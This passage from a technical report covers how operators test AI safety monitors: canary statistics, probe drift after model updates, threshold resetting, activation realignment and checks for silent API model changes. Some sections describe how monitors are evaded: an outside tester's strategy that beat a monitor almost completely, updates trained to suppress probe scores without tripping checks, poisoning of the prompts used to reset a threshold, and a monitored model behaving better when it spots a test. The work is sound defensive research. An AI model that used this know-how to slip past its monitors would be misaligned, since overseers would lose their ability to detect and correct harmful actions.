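Repeating the test every day multiplies the false alarms. At 1.9% a day, an operator should expect about seven a year, with a 44% chance of at least one in any 30 days. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously. The operator can instead wait for alarms on two consecutive days. With 20 fresh canaries a day, this happens by chance about once in seven and a half years, and it still detects the fall to 0.365 after 2.2 tests on average. The operator can also use a larger daily batch with a stricter alarm level. With 50 canaries and an alarm at 26 or fewer, a false alarm occurs about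 once in three and a half years. A fall to 0.365 sets off this alarm 99% of the time, but a fall to 0.60 does so only 16% of the time.

The operator can detect slow declines by adding up a week of results. At 20 canaries a day, that is 140 canaries. An alarm set to go off when the monitor gets 92 or fewer right detects a fall to 0.60 about 93% of the time, with roughly one false alarm a year. Using both the daily test and the weekly total makes sense.

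These calculations assume that each day's canaries are a new random sample. If the operator instead sends the same 20 items every day to a monitor that always gives the same text the same score, any change in a score means that the monitor, the model or the software between them has changed. But a year of identical results on those 20 items provides no more information about the true-positive rate than one day does. A good canary set therefore contains some fixed items and some fresh ones, and the operator analyses them separately.

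### What scores add to verdicts

If the threshold is 0.6, a dangerous canary whose score has dropped from 0.95 to 0.62 still counts as a detection. An operator who looks only at verdicts sees no change, even though another small drop would turn the detection into a miss.

Testing the average score also takes fewer canaries than counting detections. Suppose scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier table of failure states, and the monitor initially catches 70% of dangerous items. If all scores then fall by half a standard deviation, the true-positive rate drops to 51%. With 20 canaries and a false-alarm chance of about 2%, a test on the average score detects this drop 57% of the time, compared with 38% for a test on the number of detections. The advantage is smaller for an LLM monitor that gives almost everything a 0 or a 10.

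Harmless canaries quickly expose a monitor that flags everything. They measure an ordinary false-positive rate poorly, because at a rate of 1%, a daily batch of 20 produces a false flag on only about one day in five. The monitor's scores on them are more useful than its verdicts, because the operator can compare those scores with the scores on dangerous canaries. A later section uses such pairs to detect reversal.

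### Failures that a pooled rate hides

Suppose the 20 dangerous canaries come from five categories, four from each, and the monitor stops detecting one category completely. The other 16 canaries still produce about 12 detections, so the alarm at 10 or fewer fires only 22% of the time. A rule that fires when any category has no detections would catch this failure on the first test. At the normal detection rate of 0.738, a working monitor misses all four canaries in a given category 0.5% of the time, so the rule gives a false alarm in about 2.3% of tests.

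The same rule is weak against partial failures. If the detection rate in one category halves to 0.365, the monitor misses all four canaries only 16% of the time. Twenty canaries in each category would solve this, but five tests, each with a 1.9% false-alarm chance, produce at least one false alarm 9% of the time. Lowering the alarm level from 10 to 9 reduces this to about 3%, and each test still has an 85% chance of detecting the halving. Operators with dozens of categories can't test them all this closely every day, so they should test the most dangerous ones daily and rotate through the others.

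The normal rate also differs between categories, as OpenAI's published rates for biology and cybersecurity show, so each category needs its own baseline and alarm level. A combined rate can also hide gaps in particular languages or input lengths. For example, the probe that missed most long attacks in the tests by Kramár and colleagues would have looked healthy on a canary set of mostly short prompts.

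### How long a failure stays hidden

Let the operator test every T days, and let each test detect a given failure with probability p. If the failure begins at a random moment, the next test is T/2 days away on average. The number of tests needed to detect the failure averages 1/p, so after the first test there are on average 1/p − 1 more, each T days apart. The expected hidden time is

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

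If the share of dangerous items the monitor catches falls from 0.738 to 0.365, each test has a 0.93 probability of detecting the fall. Detection takes about 14 hours on average with daily tests and four days with weekly tests. With 1,000 dangerous items a day, the monitor misses 373 more a day than before, which adds up to about 215 extra misses before detection with daily tests and about 1,500 with weekly tests.

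If reviewers take D days to reach a canary's case, the hidden time grows by D. If the failure begins with a software update and the operator tests immediately afterwards, the average initial wait of T/2 disappears, which leaves T(1/p − 1), or under two hours for the daily test. The 1/p term is valid only if each test has a new chance of detecting a failure that earlier tests missed, which requires fresh canaries. If the canaries are identical and the monitor gives identical answers, a failure that escapes the first test escapes all of them.

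Engineers who look after industrial safety systems face a similar problem. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant may sit open for years, and if it has jammed, nobody knows until the plant needs it. Engineers therefore run proof tests, in which they make the valve close and check that it did. If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the valve has failed by time t after a good test is about λt when this is small. Averaging from 0 to T gives

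average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

This approximation is standard in work under IEC 61508, the international standard for such systems. A valve that jams once in 50 years and is tested yearly has λ = 0.02 per year and T = 1 year, so it fails to respond to about 1% of emergencies. The T/2 is the hidden time from the monitor formula with p = 1, since the yearly test always finds a jammed valve. With imperfect tests, a monitor is in hidden failure for about λT(1/p − 1/2) of the time. A monitor with two failures a year, daily canaries and p = 0.93 would be in hidden failure about 0.3% of the time.

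That figure is too optimistic because it applies only to failures that the canaries can detect. Proof tests have the same limitation, and engineers assume that any faults they miss stay hidden until a full overhaul. Suppose canaries can detect 80% of a monitor's failures, and only a full evaluation every six months can detect the other 20%. At two failures a year, the monitor would have an undetected failure of the first kind about 0.25% of the time and of the second kind about 10% of the time. Running the canaries hourly would eliminate most of the 0.25% but none of the 10%.

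The comparison is also limited because valves wear out at a fairly steady rate, whereas monitors often fail when somebody changes something or attackers find a weakness. Attackers will keep using a weakness they find, so the share of attacks that get through can be much higher than the share of time the monitor is failing.

### Dangers that the canaries don't resemble

The main weakness of canaries is that they measure detection only of things like themselves. If a share r of the dangerous traffic resembles the canaries, and the monitor catches a fraction a of that share and b of the rest, its real true-positive rate is

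ra + (1 − r)b

Canaries measure a. With a = 0.738, b = 0.10 and r = 0.6, the real rate is 48%. If users find new kinds of misuse and r falls to 0.3, the real rate falls to 29%, but the canary results stay the same. The difference between a and b can be very large, as it was for the high-stakes probes that Bajwa and Poesio tested on unfamiliar data.

Flags that reviewers have confirmed are the easiest source of realistic canaries, but using them makes this worse because they include only dangerous items that the monitor caught. A canary set drawn from them starts with a detection rate near 100% and contains no examples of what the monitor misses. Better sources are user reports, retrospective investigations, and attacks written by people who have not seen the monitor's results.

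Even a good set of canaries goes out of date as the traffic and the policy change, so each canary should have a review date as well as a label.

Canaries can also leak into training. A team that retrains a classifier on recent flags may include last month's canaries, and the training data of a language model used as a monitor may include a published test set. Either monitor may then recognise the wording and score it correctly without being able to detect the same danger when it is worded differently. To check for this, the operator can keep a reserve of unused canaries from the same categories and compare the monitor's catch rates on old and new ones. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 old canaries and 33 of 50 new ones of similar difficulty, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times.

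Another problem is that canaries may look unlike real traffic, for example because they all come from one account, arrive at three in the morning or share a template. Software that treats test accounts differently can give a healthy result that doesn't apply to users, and a monitored model may behave better if it recognises a test. The same problem occurs in airport baggage screening, where screeners found visible artefacts in 24% of a representative sample of projected threat images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method.

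An operator can look for such differences by training a simple classifier to separate harmless canaries from ordinary traffic. If the classifier succeeds, something about the canaries makes them recognizable. Dangerous canaries would naturally be compared with confirmed real cases, but those again include only the ones somebody caught.

### Making new canaries

A language model can refresh the test set each week by writing new items from a description of each category. This takes little work and prevents memorisation of exact wording. But generated items tend to share a style, some will be mislabelled, and a generator closely related to the monitor may leave out the same kinds of dangerous input that the monitor misses. People need to check at least a sample.

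Paraphrasing existing canaries is even cheaper and shows whether a detection depended on particular words. It adds less information than the number of items suggests, however. If m paraphrases of the same original have results with correlation ρ, then n items are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty canaries made from four originals, with five versions each and a correlation of 0.5, are worth about seven. The false-alarm rates calculated earlier would then be too low.

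Neither method produces a new kind of danger. To estimate how well a monitor would detect one, the operator can train a copy without any examples from one category and then test the copy on that category. Repeating this for each category gives a range of detection rates for harms absent from training. The live monitor should keep its full training data, since removing a category would weaken its protection. The result therefore describes the training method more than the monitor in service. The detection rates may also be too high, because the designers already knew about the category they held out, and the next unfamiliar attack may resemble the training data less than that category did.

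### Synthetic attacks at AI companies

The closest published equivalent at AI companies is Anthropic's use of synthetic attack transcripts to test the LLM monitors on its internal agents. In February 2026, Anthropic published detection rates for a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, covers two newer monitors. One reads a single output with its chain of thought, and the other also reads the preceding conversation.

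| Monitor | Test items | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| February | 187 synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks | 91% |
| February | 37 simple attack transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute | 100% |
| February | 46 attack transcripts from scholars at Apollo Research | 98% |
| February | 5 real transcripts, edited by hand | 5 of 5 |
| April, single output | Benchmark conversations selected for stealth | 96% |
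| April, single output | Synthetic chains of thought | 72% |
| April, whole conversation | Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| April, whole conversation | Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or security risks | 5 of 7 |
| April, whole conversation | Best attack strategy found by an outside tester | about 0% |

A monitor's score depends heavily on who wrote the test. The same single-output monitor scored 96% on one set and 72% on another. Anthropic says some of the misses in the harder set were cases where the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, so the correct verdict depends partly on policy. These scores are therefore better for tracking a monitor over time than for estimating how many real attacks it would catch.

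The last row shows the main weakness of canaries in practice. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. A monitor that caught every synthetic transcript of dangerous behaviour caught almost none of the attacks that used this person's best strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses reliably without being told about them. That may be right for this model, but it is a judgement about the attacker, and daily synthetic canaries would provide no evidence either way.

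The small samples are also weaker evidence than they seem. A monitor that catches only 55% of such cases would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty.

All these figures measure whether the first stage raised a flag. They don't measure the share of attacks that reach a human, which GovAI asks for. Anthropic's February numbers show how much this matters. The monitor produced about 10,000 positives a week. A second model filtered out common false positives, a tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the filter. If the researcher had picked transcripts at random from the positives, a flagged attack would have had a 1 in 500 chance of being read in full. The filter and summaries are supposed to improve those odds, but the 91% detection rate doesn't measure how much they do.

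In a small test described in the April update, Anthropic put five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day of real traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. This is essentially a canary test that follows items through the later filters, and it partly answers GovAI's criticism. But four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic had not run even this test on the second stage of its single-output monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on detection.

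The first-stage monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage surfaced neither, probably because it focused on more serious kinds of risk.

Inserting five fresh attack transcripts every week would give 260 results in a year, enough to estimate a rate near 80% to within about five percentage points. It would also show whether a change to the filters had lowered that rate. The main drawback is the time it would take reviewers. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week in April, so if four or five of the inserted transcripts reached them each week, these would make up nearly a tenth of their reading unless the company hired more reviewers.

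## Re-checking the monitor when a model is updated

Operators usually know in advance when a model will be updated, so they can test the monitor on the new model before that model takes any traffic. This makes failures caused by updates easier to catch than most. These failures mainly affect probes, which read the internals of the model they monitor. An LLM monitor has a similar problem when a provider changes the model it runs on, sometimes without notice.

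### Why a probe depends on one exact model

Training fits a probe's weights w to activations from one version of one model. Before the final squashing step, which doesn't affect the order of the scores, an item with average activation x has the score w · x + b. If an update changes x to x + δ, the score changes by w · δ.

Nothing in the training of a language model keeps w · δ small. In principle, an update could rotate all the activations at one layer and undo the rotation at the next. The model would give exactly the same answers, but an existing probe at that layer would no longer work. Operators therefore can't tell from a model's behaviour whether their probes still work after an update.

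The effect on the scores depends on how δ differs between items:

- In a *shift*, all items move by the same amount along w. The ranking survives, but the operating point changes.
- In a *stretch*, all the scores spread out from a common centre or move closer to it, with the same result.
- In a *rotation*, the direction that separates dangerous from harmless items turns away from w. The probe picks up only the part of the difference that still lies along w, so the ranking gets worse.

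The earlier bell-curve example had an AUROC of 0.98 and a true-positive rate of 70% at 1% false positives. If activations vary equally in all directions, a rotation by θ multiplies the distance between the average dangerous and harmless scores by cos θ.

| Rotation | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 70% |
| 30° | 0.96 | 56% |
| 60° | 0.84 | 18% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 1% |
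| 120° | 0.16 | about 0.01% |

A new threshold can undo the effects of a shift or a stretch, but not those of a rotation. Past 90°, the ranking reverses.

### How often updates damage the ranking

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four types of linear probe on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three types were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data, and the fourth to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes and applied up to twelve updates to each model. Testing five versions of each probe at six layers gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe type, update, layer and probe version.

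Some of the updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. The others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
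| LoRA, add-on kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, add-on merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to trust, but the percentages are less precise than you would expect from 2,520 cells, because the five versions of each probe came from overlapping samples of the same data and all the fine-tuning results come from four kinds of training run on two models. Merging the add-on into the weights also made almost no difference, so the merged and unmerged rows nearly repeat the same experiment.

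The probes for personal data had a large drop in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. They also started with the lowest AUROC, and some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the model handles personal data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the high-stakes probes lost the most, with a median fall of 11.7 percentage points in the true-positive rate.

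The fine-tuned models still contained the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations in 42 of the cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A probe may keep working even after a drastic change in the model's behaviour. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a reward taught a model to bluff about logic puzzles, but a linear probe trained beforehand could still decode the right answer from the activations.

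Most operators can re-test every probe after an update, because re-scoring stored prompts takes little compute. Those with hundreds of probes may still want to know which to test first. Duan trained a predictor to estimate the damage to each probe from facts available before the update, such as the type of update, the probe's layer and the geometry of the old activations. When only 30% of the probes could be re-tested, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing. However, it did not clearly beat a lookup table of past averages on a model it had not seen.

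### How released updates change the operating point

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes with fixed thresholds on 16 public updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe on the older version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran the same probe and threshold on the newer version. They repeated the test on a second dataset for two of the updates, giving 18 combinations of update and dataset.

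In 11 of the 18 cells, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows five of the cells. Its second column is averaged over many random splits of the data, so it can differ from the ratio of the average rates.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
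| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. An operator with 999,000 harmless items a day would get about 151,000 false flags instead of 10,000, and somebody would soon notice the increase.

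The case in the last row is more dangerous. The monitor would catch 365 of 1,000 dangerous items a day instead of 738, while false flags would fall from about 10,000 to about 550. An operator would easily notice the drop in flags but could mistake it for an improvement, because most of the missing flags would have been false alarms.

These results probably overstate how often an ordinary update causes trouble. Eight of the ten cases of rising false positives come from a first group of nine cells, mostly updates from a base model (one trained only to continue text) to a version that follows instructions. Shire and Kim also fed those models plain text without the usual chat formatting. In the second group, which is closer to real deployments, two of nine cells had at least twice as many false positives and one had at most half as many, while four late-stage training updates to models that already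 followed instructions all stayed within a factor of two. The rise from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may also be partly due to a system prompt that changed at the same time. Detection fell in only one case, which is too few to estimate how common such cases are.

Updates meant to make a model safer may be especially likely to push a monitor's false-positive rate away from its target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and on safety data. After the same amount of training, the safety versions missed the target rate by five to seven times as much as the general versions, measured on a logarithmic scale. After 25 training steps on one safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. At the layer they examined most closely, the activations for harmless inputs had moved in a direction within four degrees of perpendicular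 to w, but they had moved so far that even the small component along w changed the false-positive rate.

A general measure of similarity between the old and new activations is a poor substitute for testing the probe. In the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity index was at least 0.99 at every layer (1 is a perfect match), but the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

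### Estimating the new false-positive rate

An operator can detect most of these changes without new labels by using the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. Shire and Kim call their method the estimated-rate check:

1. Before the update, store the harmless prompts and the raw score that the probe gives each one. Calculate the mean μ₀ and standard deviation SD₀ of the scores.
2. Run the same prompts through the updated model and score them with the frozen probe. Calculate the new mean μ₁ and standard deviation SD₁.
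3. Estimate the share of harmless prompts at or above the threshold T before and after the update, treating the scores as a bell curve:

   r₀ = 1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/SD₀) and r₁ = 1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/SD₁)

   where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.
4. Raise an alarm if G = r₁/r₀ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

If the probe has several versions, G is the average of their ratios. The scores should be taken before the squeezing step, because squeezed scores pile up near 0 and 1 and don't form a bell curve.

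Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A 1% false-positive rate then puts the threshold at 2.326. If the update raises the mean by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.826 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of harmless prompts reach it.

| Change in the harmless scores | Estimated false-positive rate | G | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0 | No |
| Mean up by 0.5 SD | 3.4% | 3.4 | Yes |
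| Mean down by 0.5 SD | 0.24% | 0.24 | Yes |
| SD 20% larger | 2.6% | 2.6 | Yes |
| SD 20% smaller | 0.18% | 0.18 | Yes |
| Mean up by 0.5 SD, SD 20% smaller | 1.1% | 1.1 | No |

If the spread doesn't change, a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction is enough to raise the alarm. In the last row, the shift and the change in spread nearly cancel at the threshold, so no alarm is needed even though the scores have changed a lot.

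Shire and Kim tested this check and several alternatives at many layers of the models in their first group, which gave 156 cells. They counted a cell as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Sensitivity is the share of damaged cells that a check flagged, and specificity is the share of the other cells that it did not flag.

| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
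| Estimated rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Counting stored prompts at or above the threshold | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| KS test for any difference in the scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.479 | above 0.898 |
| AUROC rule (fell by 0.05 or more, or ended below 0.70) | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The AUROC rule misses nearly everything because shifts and stretches don't change the order of the scores. The KS test has the opposite problem, since it reacts to changes in the middle of the distribution that don't affect the number of flags. Average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from the monitor's own confidence, missed about half the damage at the cut-off Shire and Kim used. However, it ranked the cells from least to most damaged slightly better than the estimated rate did.

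False alarms matter more when fewer updates do damage. About two-thirds of the 156 cells were damaged. If only a third of updates did damage, as in Shire and Kim's second group, and each check kept the same sensitivity and specificity, 82% of the estimated-rate check's alarms would be correct, compared with 51% of the KS test's.

Counting the prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the bell curve and is easier to explain. But with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the count is only about ten and can vary by about three by chance, while the bell curve's mean and standard deviation use all 1,000 scores. Real scores often have more extreme values than the bell curve allows for. When Shire and Kim artificially shifted all the scores, the check's specificity fell to 0.568. An operator with 5,000 or more harmless prompts could count those above the threshold instead of using the bell curve.

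### Why harmless prompts aren't enough

Neither the estimate nor the count uses any dangerous items, so neither can measure the true-positive rate. If an update lowers the scores of dangerous items by one standard deviation and leaves those of harmless items unchanged, the true-positive rate in the bell-curve example falls from 70% to 32%, but G is exactly 1.

In Shire and Kim's tests, the true-positive and false-positive rates usually moved in the same direction, and the true-positive rate rose in all ten cases where the false-positive rate at least doubled. With the Qwen update in the earlier table, however, the false-positive rate barely changed while the true-positive rate fell from 74.3% to 69.7%, which means 46 more misses per 1,000 dangerous items.

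Someone who controls the update can make the gap much larger. Shire and Kim trained models to lower the probe's scores on one category of harm while keeping everything else close to normal. For one of the three categories they targeted, three out of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering the estimated-rate check or the AUROC rule. Checking the probe on 47 to 99 labelled dangerous prompts per category revealed all three of those attempts. This was a somewhat easy test of the labelled-prompt check, because Shire and Kim designed the check after seeing the attack's results and the attacker did not try to evade it.

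The operator should therefore re-score labelled dangerous prompts along with the harmless ones. The existing canaries are sufficient if each category has enough of them to show a fall.

### Simulated noise and real updates

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts), then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. At a noise level of 0.02, AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. In a run with slightly more noise, the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8.

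The linear classifier's confidence stays high because noise adds a random amount to the score, which can push it far onto the wrong side of zero as easily as the right side. The squeezing function turns any score far from zero into a confident answer. An operator who watches average confidence could therefore miss a complete loss of ranking, whatever caused it.

The experiment is less convincing as a simulation of real updates. Sahoo and colleagues equate a noise level of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°, but their formula implies about 31°, because the noise has that standard deviation in each of 896 dimensions and so has a total length of about 0.6 when the embedding has length 1. The noise is also independent for each text, whereas a real update applies the same weight change to every text and so tends to move similar texts together. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse after adding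 the same vector to every embedding, which is hard to explain because a common shift should leave the order of the scores almost unchanged. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

| | Sahoo and colleagues | Duan | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Noise added to embeddings | Quantisation and fine-tuning | Mostly public releases |
| Effect on ranking | AUROC falls to chance | Large drops in 2% of quantisation cells, 43–54% of fine-tuning cells | AUROC changes by at most 0.0058 |
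| Effect at the old threshold | Confident errors | Not measured | False-positive rate at least doubles or halves in 11 of 18 cells |
| Advice | Labelled tests and retraining at every update | Re-test after fine-tuning, then realign | Re-measure after every update, then re-set the threshold |

Duan's study and Shire and Kim's both used real updates, but their rankings still differ. This may be partly because Duan combined the results from six layers, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer where each probe worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. Duan's probes also read only the last token of the prompt, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. Neither study tested whether these differences explain why the rankings differ.

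It is sensible for operators to follow the shared advice and test the monitor on labelled data after every update. Sahoo and colleagues are right about this, even if real updates usually change a model much less than the noise they used. Retraining the monitor every time is harder to justify, because many frozen probes still work after an update and a repair that takes less work is often enough.

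### Re-setting the threshold and realigning the activations

The easiest repair is to reset the threshold. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. In Shire and Kim's first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It doesn't guarantee the old true-positive rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the reset threshold caught 35.1% of dangerous prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. In seven of the other eight cells, detection stayed close to its old level or rose. The figures don't directly cover the most dangerous case, a fall in false positives, because none of these nine cells had started with one. The nearly unchanged AUROC suggests that a new threshold would recover most of the lost detection there too.

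The prompts used to set the new threshold must really be harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-positive target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker replaces ten of the prompts with dangerous ones that score very high, the new threshold will be above nearly all other scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of dangerous prompts. A few labelling mistakes could cause a milder version of this problem, so someone should read the highest-scoring prompts before accepting a new threshold.

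Recent traffic is a poor replacement for the stored prompts. An operator could choose a new threshold that flags the same share of traffic as before, but this assumes that the base rate of dangerous prompts has not changed. When Shire and Kim raised it from 1% to 5% during an update, the extra dangerous prompts pushed the threshold up, and the true-positive rate fell to between 20% and 32%.

Realignment repairs the activations instead. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation x into an approximation of the old one. The operator then runs the frozen probe on A · x instead of x. Duan tried this on 216 cells, and it worked in all 111 that needed repair. For personal data, it brought AUROC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Matrices fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts made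 the probes worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models' activations.

Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. An operator also needs the false-positive rate to stay close to its target. Shire and Kim checked this rate after realignment in 27 tests (three sets of nine), counting it as off target if it differed from the target by more than a factor of 1.5. It was off target in all 27 tests when the realignment matrix was fitted by ridge regression, a common method that favours small coefficients, and in 13 when the matrix was restricted to rotations and reflections. Ridge regression probably did worse because it pulls its predictions towards the average, which changes how many scores reach the threshold.

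These results are compatible, because realignment repairs the ranking and a new threshold repairs the operating point. An operator can combine them when a model is about to change:

1. Before the old model goes out of service, store its scores and activations for a fixed set of harmless and dangerous prompts. Without the old activations, realignment isn't possible later.
2. Run the same prompts through the new model, using the exact chat formatting, system prompt and precision planned for live use.
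3. Measure the true-positive and false-positive rates at the old threshold, as well as AUROC.
4. If AUROC has held but the rates have moved, re-set the threshold. If AUROC has fallen, realign the activations or retrain the probe, and then re-set the threshold.
5. Measure the true-positive rate again on dangerous prompts that played no part in the repair.
6. Release the model, the probe and the threshold together, under one version number, so that nobody can update one without the others.

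Changing only the hardware seems much safer. Shire and Kim ran one model with the same weights on two types of graphics processor. The activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3%.

### When a provider changes the model behind an LLM monitor

An LLM monitor reads text, so it doesn't need to match the internals of the model it watches, but its scores depend on the model it runs on. If the operator uses that model through an API, the provider can change it while the monitor's prompt, threshold and software stay the same.

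Updating a model can change its scores greatly. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares how two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, 4.6 and 5.5, judged the same research papers. The prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, but version 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and version 5.5 accepted 12%. When the instructions and software were changed in other ways, the gap was still between 43 and 74 percentage points. Reviewing papers differs from detecting danger, but both tasks turn a model's opinion into a number and compare it with a cut-off. Careful wording in the prompt evidently can't guarantee that two versions will use the scale the same way.

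*Pinned versions* are the simplest protection. Many providers offer both a name for one fixed version of a model and a general name that always points to the latest version. The operator should use the fixed name for the monitor and log the version the provider reports with each reply. Before the provider retires a version, the operator can run the old and new ones on the same transcripts and choose a new threshold.

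Pinning doesn't cover everything that affects the output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The operator should therefore also re-run fixed prompts on a schedule, and can use the fixed items in the canary set for this. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a similar set of human-labelled items, called anchors, which the system inserts into a model's normal work at regular intervals.

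As with canaries, a few dozen anchors are enough to detect a big change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports an essay-marking experiment in which a test of agreement with the reference marks detected a large shift 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% of the time with 50. A test of marking severity was more efficient and also showed the direction and size of the shift, which the operator needs to correct it.

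As with a probe, the right correction depends on what has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the scores only if the whole scale has moved up or down. If the ranking of items has changed, adjusting the scale can't restore the old order, so the new model has to score everything again. If the new model can no longer tell the items apart, the operator shouldn't use its scores. For a live monitor, that would mean switching to another model until the problem is solved.

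### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

Labelled anchors measure what matters most, but running many of them every hour can be expensive. Cheaper tests check only whether the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares two collections of answers to the same prompts. An operator can use it to check whether an interface has changed by comparing current answers with earlier ones.

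The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of old answers, pairs of new answers and mixed pairs, and then calculates

distance = (old with old) + (new with new) − 2 × (old with new)

Suppose two old answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If the model is the same, an old answer and a new one should also match at about 20 positions, and the distance is about 0. If they match at only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. To judge whether a distance of 12 could be due to chance, the test pools the old and new answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often the distance between the groups is at least 12.

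Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and hidden watermarks, using 25 prompts with about ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. They then tried it on 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

Later tests need far less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log-probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the test averages them over repeated requests and measures how far the averages have moved. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning in many cases.

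Many interfaces don't provide log-probabilities. For these, the 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for the first token of the answer. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them. The operator sends five such prompts three times each. If the ties are exact and the model hasn't changed, each prompt has a 25% chance of producing the same token all three times, so all five do so in only about one in a thousand tests.

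The table gives each method's AUROC for telling slightly altered models from unaltered ones, and the cost of testing hourly for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The last row comes from a slightly different set of models.

| What the test compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied first words | 0.90 | $2.20 |

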